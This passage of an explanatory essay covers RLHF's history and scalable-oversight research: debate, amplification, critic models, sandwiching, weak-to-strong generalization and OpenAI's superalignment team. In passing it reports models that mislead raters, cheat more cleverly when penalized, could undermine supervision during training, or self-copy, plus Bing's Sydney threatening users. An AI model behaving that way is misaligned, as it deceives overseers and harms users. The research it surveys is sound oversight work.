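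The plan therefore required RLHF to work, with help, on a research assistant about as good as a person, not on superhuman systems. But RLHF's developers acknowledged that even the least capable model that could help with the research might already be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned. They also allowed that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, though they thought a good signal would still be necessary.

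Another risk was that the assistants would speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. Leike had warned in March 2022, in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, that a system very similar to the one he wanted might do this, because most of the time spent on experimental alignment research goes to the same kind of work as other machine learning research.

### Where the reasons conflict

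How well RLHF needs to work depends on its purpose. Building debate on top of it requires a reward model that stays accurate when a model is trained against it, while a reward model that fails is more useful for studying failures. Researchers comparing methods need a carefully tuned version of RLHF, but a developer who only wants a product to sell can stop much earlier. In 2022, Cotra thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining pure human feedback, though she accepted the reasons for having developed it.

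If developers would have used RLHF anyway, safety researchers deserve less blame for any harm it did, but also less credit for its benefits. When one of his critics raised this, Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. He thought his team had started before RLHF was commercially important, which gave alignment research a head start on work that companies would have done later, when they needed it. His position is consistent only if the early work did not also help companies make money from AI sooner.

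### Whether RLHF sped up commercial AI

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought RLHF had sped up AI development. In his replies to Christiano, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He noted that GPT-3's release had not led any other company focused on AI capabilities to set up its own RLHF training, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. His best guess was that ChatGPT's effect equaled that of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

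Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", partly because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved. He argued that it would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also thought Schulman's team would have used RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano's work. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, and that a strong argument against RLHF might have stopped him from using it.

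Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly because they were counting different things. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, but Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside companies such as Google. By that measure, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he would probably agree.

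Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guessed that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and he worried about a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

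In February 2023, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had been threatening and insulting users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, imitation alone did not produce a product that a company could sell. Someone replied that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that better models trained without RLHF did not.

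Later events count against Christiano's claim that imitation is nearly as good. Developers have kept using human preferences in training, and his 2020 paper on summarization had already reported that a small model trained on human feedback beat a much larger one trained to imitate people. But raters' preference for one model's answers does not show how much money that model would make.

His claim that other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway is harder to check. According to AXRP, by 2024 Meta used RLHF for its Llama models and Anthropic used variants of it. But Meta adopted it after seeing ChatGPT succeed, and Anthropic's founders included people who had developed it at OpenAI, so neither case shows what would have happened if Christiano's team had never started working on RLHF.

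Nobody can test the estimate of weeks lost to RLHF, or Christiano's argument that holding RLHF back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later. He reasoned that people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. AI has since progressed faster than he expected, which makes any lost weeks matter more but does not show how many of them RLHF was responsible for.

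### Whether RLHF hides problems

Another objection is that RLHF removes bad-looking behaviour without removing its cause, giving developers a false sense of security. Christiano agreed that some outputs look fine but are bad. He answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have weak raters train a model and stronger ones check it. He thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading or overpowering their supervisors. He also doubted that leaving superficial problems in place would push developers into deeper solutions, and thought they would more likely find another quick fix or use RLHF later.

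Shlegeris conceded more, saying he expected companies to make models that were only superficially aligned and thought these models would fool some researchers and policymakers. But since a little RLHF is enough to produce such a model, he did not think a boycott by safety researchers would have made much difference.

The evidence since then partly supports Christiano. Researchers have used RLHF to study flattery and models that mislead raters, and the faults in GPT-4o were obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw an update. But developers adopted RLHF before much of this study took place. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a survey of more than 250 papers, noted that relatively little public work had organized the method's problems, even though it had become the industry's default. And when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, as the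 critics feared.

Critics also argued that other quick fixes would be safer, such as filtering, in which a developer generates many outputs and uses a second model to pick the best. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, one commenter imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one harmful sentence that a faulty reward model scores at 100,000. A developer who picks at random from the sentences scoring above 99 has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the harmful one.

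RLHF has more trouble with this sentence. If the starting model is equally likely to write any of the sentences, training with a drift penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of each one by exp(reward/β). To keep the harmful sentence below half of all outputs, β has to be above about 7,200. At that weight, the best ordinary sentence is only about 1.4 per cent more likely than the worst ordinary one, so training has achieved almost nothing. With a much lighter penalty, the model writes the harmful sentence nearly every time.

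The example depends on an enormous error in the reward model, and filtering can also be unsafe. A developer who always picks the highest-scoring of several million outputs would probably choose the harmful sentence too. Leo Gao and colleagues compared the two methods experimentally, using a second reward model to represent true preferences, and found that the relationship between the optimized scores and the true scores was similar for both.

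### Whether the whole approach is impractical

The most serious objection was that training AI on human evaluations could never lead to a solution, so the first step was pointless. Critics added that work on RLHF made it harder for researchers to agree that the approach was hopeless. Christiano accepted that if it was hopeless, most of the benefits of his work would not be real, which would be a strong argument against doing it. He disagreed that it was hopeless, because the critics' arguments mostly concerned AI beyond human level.

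Christiano also disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that aligning AI is extremely difficult. Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replied that some of these plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers can build complicated systems in small steps.

Later events support him on the engineering. In 2017 many researchers doubted that anyone could train AI on expensive human judgments, and five years later OpenAI was training its main products this way. But this does not show whether the approach can work on superhuman systems, because people can still judge much of what current models produce.

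## Methods meant to help people judge harder tasks

Suppose a company is training a model to summarize novels, but its raters don't have time to read the books. RLHF's developers proposed several ways to help raters with tasks like this, all of which use AI to do part of the judging. Each relies on an assumption about what people can still check themselves.

### Splitting a task into smaller ones

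In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of copies of the model in training, and the model then learns to give the same answer by itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a cycle that would work like this for a novel:

1. The person splits the question "What happens in this book?" into easier ones, such as what happens in each chapter.
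2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines the answers into a summary of the book.
4. The model trains on the result until it can write such a summary in one go, and copies of the improved model help with the next question.

At first the model answers at random and gives the person no useful help, so it can learn only the simple answers that the person can give alone. Once it has learned those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

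Amplification assumes that a person with several copies of the model can solve problems that a single copy can't. This is true of hard problems only if people can split them into easier ones.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one of them, the model received a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and had to work out where a number ends up after the rule is applied up to 64 times. A question about 64 steps splits into two questions about 32 steps. The model learned the five problems almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But because a program took the person's place, the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

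Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a simpler version on novels. A fixed rule split each book into sections, and the model summarized the sections and then its own summaries. Each step made the text five to ten times shorter, so a 100,000-word novel that shrinks tenfold three times becomes a 100-word summary. Raters judged each step separately, so they didn't have to read the whole book, which the team estimated would have cost more than 50 times as much per piece of training data.

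To test the summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote a summary of their own and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 15 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 5 and a few scored 6, but on average they were significantly worse than the ones people wrote. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes built up from step to step. Training on the later steps didn't fix this, and the last model trained on all the steps was noticeably worse than the one before it.

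Some of the mistakes came from splitting the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he wanted to marry her. A rater who saw the same passage could easily have approved this. Wu and colleagues also worried about mystery novels, where a detail matters only because of something that happens much later, and about resentment that builds through hints too small for any chapter summary to include. Splitting the book made the summaries much less work to judge, but it also hid some of what a reader of the whole book would notice.

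### Having two models argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to win debates against each other. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things.

For example, the question might be who committed the murder in a novel that the judge hasn't read. One model says the butler did it. The other says it was the doctor, and quotes a passage in which the butler is in another country on the night of the murder. The judge reads that passage instead of the whole book. This works only if the models can't invent quotations.

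Irving and colleagues showed how a short debate could settle a question that would take a judge far too long to work out. Their example was counting prime numbers, but the same procedure can check how often a name appears in a 512-page novel. One model claims the name appears 300 times and gives a figure for each half of the book. If the total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too, and the other model points to that half. The first model then divides that half in the same way. After nine rounds they are arguing about one page, and the judge can count the names on it.

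In theory, a judge who can only do quick checks could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This requires both models to play perfectly. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP does.

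People are not algorithms, though, and the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said this has to be tested for each kind of task. It is probably true of the butler's alibi, which one quotation can disprove. It may not be true if one model claims that a marriage in the novel is happy and the evidence against this is fifty small hints, since the judge may lose patience before the honest model has presented them all.

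The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see just a few pixels of each picture, and two models took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 per cent to 88.9 per cent, and with four it raised it from 48.2 to 85.2. The models couldn't lie about a pixel, so the experiment gives little evidence about debates in words.

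### Training models to find flaws

Recursive reward modeling uses RLHF to train both the main model and the models that help people judge its work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and his co-authors give the example of training a model to write fantasy novels. An unaided rater would have to read every novel, so developers first train a helper model to do easier jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking the spelling and describing how the characters develop. Most educated people can do these jobs, so raters can judge them. The helper then assists the raters with the novels, and the novel-writing model might later help them judge something harder.

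This method works only if judging work is easier than producing it at every level, and if the helpers check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist model can earn a high reward for a novel whose ending doesn't.

Leike and his co-authors didn't know whether mistakes would accumulate. If there were ten levels, each got its judgments right 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake at any level spoiled the result, the final judgment would be right only about 60 per cent of the time. They hoped developers could train models to look for and correct mistakes from the levels below.

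The simplest helper is a critic, a model that reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. This relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, as does Christiano's reply about security holes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critics at OpenAI on short texts such as stories and news articles. One text was a story about a king who is a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting described it as a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

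Raters who could see the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than raters working alone. They also found the planted flaw 50 per cent more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading. The texts were short enough for raters to read in full, so the critiques helped them notice flaws they could have found on their own.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws they don't describe, in which case raters can't check those flaws.

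OpenAI's later critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the team used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Because the contractors already knew about one serious bug, they could easily see which critiques had missed it.

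Contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors preferred the models' critiques to these reviews 63 per cent of the time on programs with naturally occurring errors, and more than 80 per cent of the time on programs with planted bugs. But the critics reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

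McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had already called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again, and in 24 per cent of these cases the contractor agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the critic chose which answers people reviewed again, and a confident critique may have swayed the contractors. Still, the critic found real mistakes in data that OpenAI was using for training.

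The researchers didn't train a model on the improved judgments to see if it wrote better code, because that would have been too expensive. They assumed that it would write better code, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

Finding more bugs doesn't always help people judge programs more accurately. Leike (2024) described an experiment in which people judged whether a program was correct without running it, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave that July after leaving OpenAI. The researchers knew the right answer from test cases. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

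In the same talk he described training models to write answers that are easier to check. One model tries to convince a small checking model with correct solutions to school maths problems, and another tries to convince it with wrong ones, while the checker learns to tell them apart. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate as this training went on, but less accurate when the researchers trained a model only to be correct. However, the model with the clearer solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have.

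### Testing the help on tasks that experts can check

To test whether a method helps people judge a task, researchers need to know the right answers, but these methods are meant for tasks that nobody can judge. In 2021, Cotra suggested a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model could do better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get good results from the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. If the task is about a novel, the non-experts would be people who haven't had time to read it, and the experts would be people who have.

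The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone may be in with a superhuman system: the model has information they lack, and they can't be sure when to trust its answers. Unlike with a superhuman system, someone can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version run at Anthropic. People answered four-option multiple-choice questions, either from specialized exams or about stories of around 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat as much as they liked with an Anthropic language model, which often made mistakes. The study used published answers in place of experts.

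| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, one person closed just over half the gap to the experts on the exam questions and almost two thirds of it on the stories. The participants worked out useful tactics, such as asking for individual facts before an answer, testing each option in a fresh conversation, and asking for quotations they could find in the story.

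The experiment was small, with 100 questions for each condition and four people for each kind of question. Each group started with five people, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one who did better alone than the model did, since sandwiching needs people who lack knowledge the model has. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked, but nobody could give them the right answers on a task beyond human judgment.

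The model's help also made people overconfident. On the exam questions where the combined vote gave the highest confidence, about one in five answers was wrong. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

Debate has had larger tests. The earliest, with people as both debaters and judges, failed to make the judges significantly more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with language models as debaters. The models could read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The debate lasted three rounds and was limited to 900 words in total.

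Human judges who saw only a question about a story and its two possible answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Judges who also read a debate were right 88 per cent of the time, about as often as people who can read the story. When language models did the judging, debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time. With a consultant, human judges were right 78 per cent of the time and model judges 54 per cent, both worse than with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A rater in plain RLHF is in a similar position when an answer includes arguments in its own favour and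 nobody argues against it.

These judges had the skill to answer the questions but hadn't read the story. A person supervising a superhuman system could have all the information and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and science, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. The study used nine tasks in all, with 128 questions for each.

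Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did little or no better with a debate than by answering the question alone. Kenton and colleagues said the evidence for debate would have been strong if it had clearly beaten judges working alone or matched judges who had the whole text, and that it did neither. They stayed optimistic, partly because developers train language models to answer questions much more than to judge arguments, so the judges may have lacked a skill that training could teach them.

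In another version of the experiment, the models chose which answer to defend, as a model in real use does. Judges believed a consultant just as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Training on those judgments would reinforce the model's mistakes. In a debate, judges were much better at noticing that the model had chosen the wrong answer, though slightly more likely to reject a correct one.

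None of the models in these experiments had been trained by debate. The theory predicts honest arguments only after long training has taught the models to exploit every weakness in each other and in the judge. *AI safety via debate* treated the game informally, and researchers are still working on the theory. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), for example, analyses mathematically how superintelligent debaters would behave.

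### What happens as models get stronger

A method for supervising superhuman systems should work better, or at least no worse, as the systems improve. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because it helped the side with the correct answer more, but they became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. These results support Irving's claim about lies, at least for questions that a quotation can settle. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters also made judges more accurate on a wider range of tasks, but by a smaller amount.

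Other evidence suggests that the truth's advantage may shrink. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people of true or false answers. When people were unsure of their own answer, the models were as persuasive with falsehoods as with truths. Falsehoods did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. People gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and almost half of those were wrong. The truth also helped the models less than it helped human persuaders, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. The models had no opponent to expose them, so the results apply more to consultancy than to debate. But a person judging a superhuman system's work would usually be unsure of the right answer.

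Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap between supervisor and system widens. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker player and a stronger one, and rated the players with Elo scores. In chess, which also uses Elo scores, a player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. The four games they used were a debate, the party game Mafia, a game about code with hidden backdoors, and a wargame.

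They then used the results to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In this method, a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, much as Leike hoped each generation of models would help to align the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that it would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in the debate game, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10 per cent in the backdoor game and 9.4 per cent in the wargame. The chances were lower for stronger systems. These predictions come from a mathematical model of games between AI systems, so the exact figures are weak evidence about human raters.

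### Tasks that no expert can check

In the experiments by Bowman and Khan, help made people's answers 18 to 28 percentage points more accurate. That is a large improvement, but the help mostly made up for a lack of time, access to a text or specialist knowledge. There is much less evidence that help can replace understanding. The closest tests of this were the code reviews, where the gain in accuracy might have been noise, and Kenton's tasks without hidden information, where debate barely helped. So people can judge more with help than without it, but none of these experiments measures how far help raises the limit on what people can evaluate.

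None of them went beyond what experts can check either, because the researchers needed trusted answers or judges to score the results. Leike said in his 2024 talk that sandwiching was "not going to scale", because at some point nobody will be able to pay for a better expert. He also would not want to let an AI system's plan go ahead to find out whether it would hurt someone.

He suggested damaging outputs on purpose, as in the work on CriticGPT. Researchers could take a summary of a book that nobody has read, change one event in it, and see whether raters with AI help prefer the original. They can do this without knowing how good the original is, because the changed version is probably worse. A planted mistake may be much easier to spot than one a superhuman system would make by itself, so he also wanted to train models to plant flaws that are as subtle and as serious as possible.

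The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* raises the question of what people should do if a system trained with these methods seems to be misbehaving. The system may have gone wrong, or it may have understood something they haven't. If they overrule it whenever they disagree, they are back to judging unaided, but if they never overrule it, they are no longer supervising it.

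Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Transformer in 2026 that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He also expected many things to start breaking down once models far exceeded human ability.

In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike offered a tentative explanation for his team's lack of progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult tasks without clear right answers. These tasks had been the focus of the team's scalable oversight research for a good part of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had trusted answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to add. Deciding which of two summaries better captures a novel's mood might be such a task, if people choose no better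 after an hour of argument than they did at first.

If the guess is right, the methods may still work on other tasks, but to test them the team would need tasks where reasoning helps, no program can check the answer, and somebody still knows it. There will be fewer such tasks as models improve.

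## The superalignment programme and its premise

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would look for ways to align AI systems too capable for people to supervise. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. They called the work superalignment because it aimed to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They believed such AI could arrive within the decade.

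In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that techniques such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI. They expected that people would be unable to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and concluded that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Eleven months earlier, Leike, Schulman and Wu had written more cautiously that they did not expect RLHF to be enough. The 2023 announcement also advertised jobs, so Leike and Sutskever had a reason to present the problem as urgent and unsolved.

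In a footnote, they named two other assumptions that might fail. Developers assume that a model will keep behaving well in situations its training did not cover, and that it cannot detect and undermine their supervision during training. If either assumption is wrong, accurate ratings would not be enough.

The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027, with evidence that would convince other researchers. OpenAI committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over the same four years. Leike told Filan that this meant 20 per cent of everything OpenAI already had or had ordered, and that it might exceed all other investment in alignment. The team had about 20 people, and he thought it unlikely to grow past 100. He said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

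### Why the team aimed at an automated researcher

The team planned to have an AI system do alignment research, rather than align superintelligence directly. It kept this idea from the 2022 plan and now called the system an automated alignment researcher. The team wanted the system to be about as good as a person, and would then run many copies of it. The copies would work out how to align a better version of themselves, which would continue the work.

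Leike still thought this was a much easier target, partly because people would want far more certainty about a superintelligence than tests can provide. They might even want a mathematical guarantee, and he did not know what one would look like.

The automated researcher also would not have to compete with other products. A company that makes its chatbot safer but much less capable may lose customers to a rival. An automated researcher only has to be useful to the team that built it, so the team could train it in safer but less efficient ways, such as rewarding each small step instead of the final result.

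The main attraction was that computing power could stand in for scarce researchers. Suppose AI systems do a share s of the work almost instantly and people do the rest. Output can then rise by a factor of up to

1 / (1 − s)

Automating 90 per cent of the work allows ten times the output, 99 per cent allows 100 times, and 99.9 per cent allows 1,000 times. This is why Leike wanted to automate at least 99 per cent. But these figures leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes 5 per cent of the time that the research used to take, output can rise at most twentyfold. Checking less would raise that limit, but the team would have to trust the system more.

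The 2022 plan had acknowledged that a system capable enough to help might already be dangerous. Filan asked what would be left for the team to solve if it could align such a system. Leike answered that aligning superintelligence would still be a harder problem. He proposed measuring each model's research ability and its dangerous skills, such as lying consistently or copying itself to other computers, to find out which developed first.

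He also thought the researcher would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment requires thinking about the whole project. Leike said the instructions could describe the larger goal, while people judged straight away whether each suggestion looked promising. The plan therefore depends on the researcher being useful before its ideas become too difficult for people to judge.

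Leike estimated an 85 per cent chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put the team's chance of succeeding within four years, a harder goal, at 15 per cent.

### Using a small model to supervise a large one

Leike had originally planned for people to check a random sample of everything a model did. The unchecked tasks would then be of the same kind as the checked ones, so he would not have to rely on the model behaving well on other kinds of tasks. But Sutskever and others at OpenAI wondered whether researchers could learn to predict and improve how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Collin Burns led the team's work on this question.

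That December, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) published the programme's best-known experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had no superhuman model to test, so a small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. They started with models from the same family as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in its original training as the smallest.

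The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

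They summarized the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the large model gets 70 per cent after learning from it, and the ceiling is 90 per cent. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 33 per cent. It would be zero if the large model did no better than the small one, and 100 per cent if it reached the ceiling despite the small model's wrong labels.

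A large model can outperform its supervisor if the labels only have to bring out a skill it already learned from training on text. But it may instead learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data, plain training on the labels should make it imitate the supervisor perfectly, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

Burns and colleagues used 22 public collections of language questions, a set of chess puzzles, and the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

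| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest models | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Finding the best move in a chess puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size helped, especially for the largest models |
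| Predicting which ChatGPT answer raters prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers added about 10 to 20 points |

The large models beat their supervisors in almost every case. But in chess, larger students recovered less of the gap when they had the same supervisor. The researchers therefore had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one. This resembles Leike's idea that each generation of AI could help to align the next. The method helped in chess but made little difference to the language questions and none to reward modeling. The researchers concluded that it would not be enough by itself.

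### Letting the large model disagree

The most successful change was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the large model for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. For example, the large model might give a statement a 20 per cent chance of being true when the label is "true". Ordinary training pushes that estimate towards 100 per cent. If the model's own answer, "false", counts for three quarters of the training target and the label for one quarter, training pushes the estimate only towards 25 per cent.

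The confidence loss helps when the large model is right more often than its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements and gets 600 right. The large model agrees with 540 of the correct labels and copies 240 of the 400 wrong ones, so it gets 700 right. If the confidence loss cuts the copied mistakes to 80 and changes nothing else, the model gets 860 right. With a ceiling of 900, the PGR rises from 33 per cent to 87 per cent.

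The same term can strengthen the large model's own mistakes. In the experiments, training with it worked slightly worse than plain training when the large model was not much larger than its supervisor, and it made some of the language results worse.

The researchers found signs that the large model copied the small model's mistakes even when training data was limited. When the gap between the models was wide, the large model's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on language questions and 5 on reward modeling. But finding the peak required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system.

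### What the experiment says about plain RLHF

Burns and colleagues concluded that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". Their reward-modeling result bears on this most directly, because the reward model is the part of RLHF that learns from raters. If the supervisor were right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling were 75 per cent, a reward model that recovered 10 per cent of the gap between them (a PGR of 10 per cent) would be right only 61.5 per cent of the time.

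They did not train a system to score well on these reward models, but listed this as a test for later work. Such training would probably have made the results worse, since reinforcement learning tends to exploit a reward model's errors.

The experiment differs in important ways from people supervising superhuman systems. Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may easily copy people's mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no special training in imitating small ones, and larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller models did.

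The large models had also probably seen people answer similar questions online. No one has written down superhuman answers, so a superhuman system might have to learn its skills in some other way, and raters might find those skills harder to draw out. To check whether this ruled out the whole approach, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. Those models still did much better than AlexNet.

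Both differences probably make the experiment's results better than they would be on the real problem, which strengthens the warning about plain RLHF and weakens the hope that simple fixes will be enough. But human supervisors can ask an AI assistant for help or leave out cases they don't understand, which a small model labelling a fixed set of examples can't do.

Researchers have continued to look for better methods. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites several, including ones that use weak supervision to teach models to reason or combine it with scalable oversight. The gains are sometimes small. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters labelled answers for models with 7 billion and 14 billion. A new way of using the small model's confidence raised the average score,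 as judged by another AI model, from 55.8 to 56.6 per cent.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike posted on 17 May that the previous day had been his last, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its other research. About 25 people were left on the team, which had existed for less than a year.

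Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety work had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, even though the team's total use stayed far below that share.

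One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, a small share in the first year would not have broken the promise, but the company would still have had to deliver the rest.

Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. None of the sources gave a figure for how much it received. All spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

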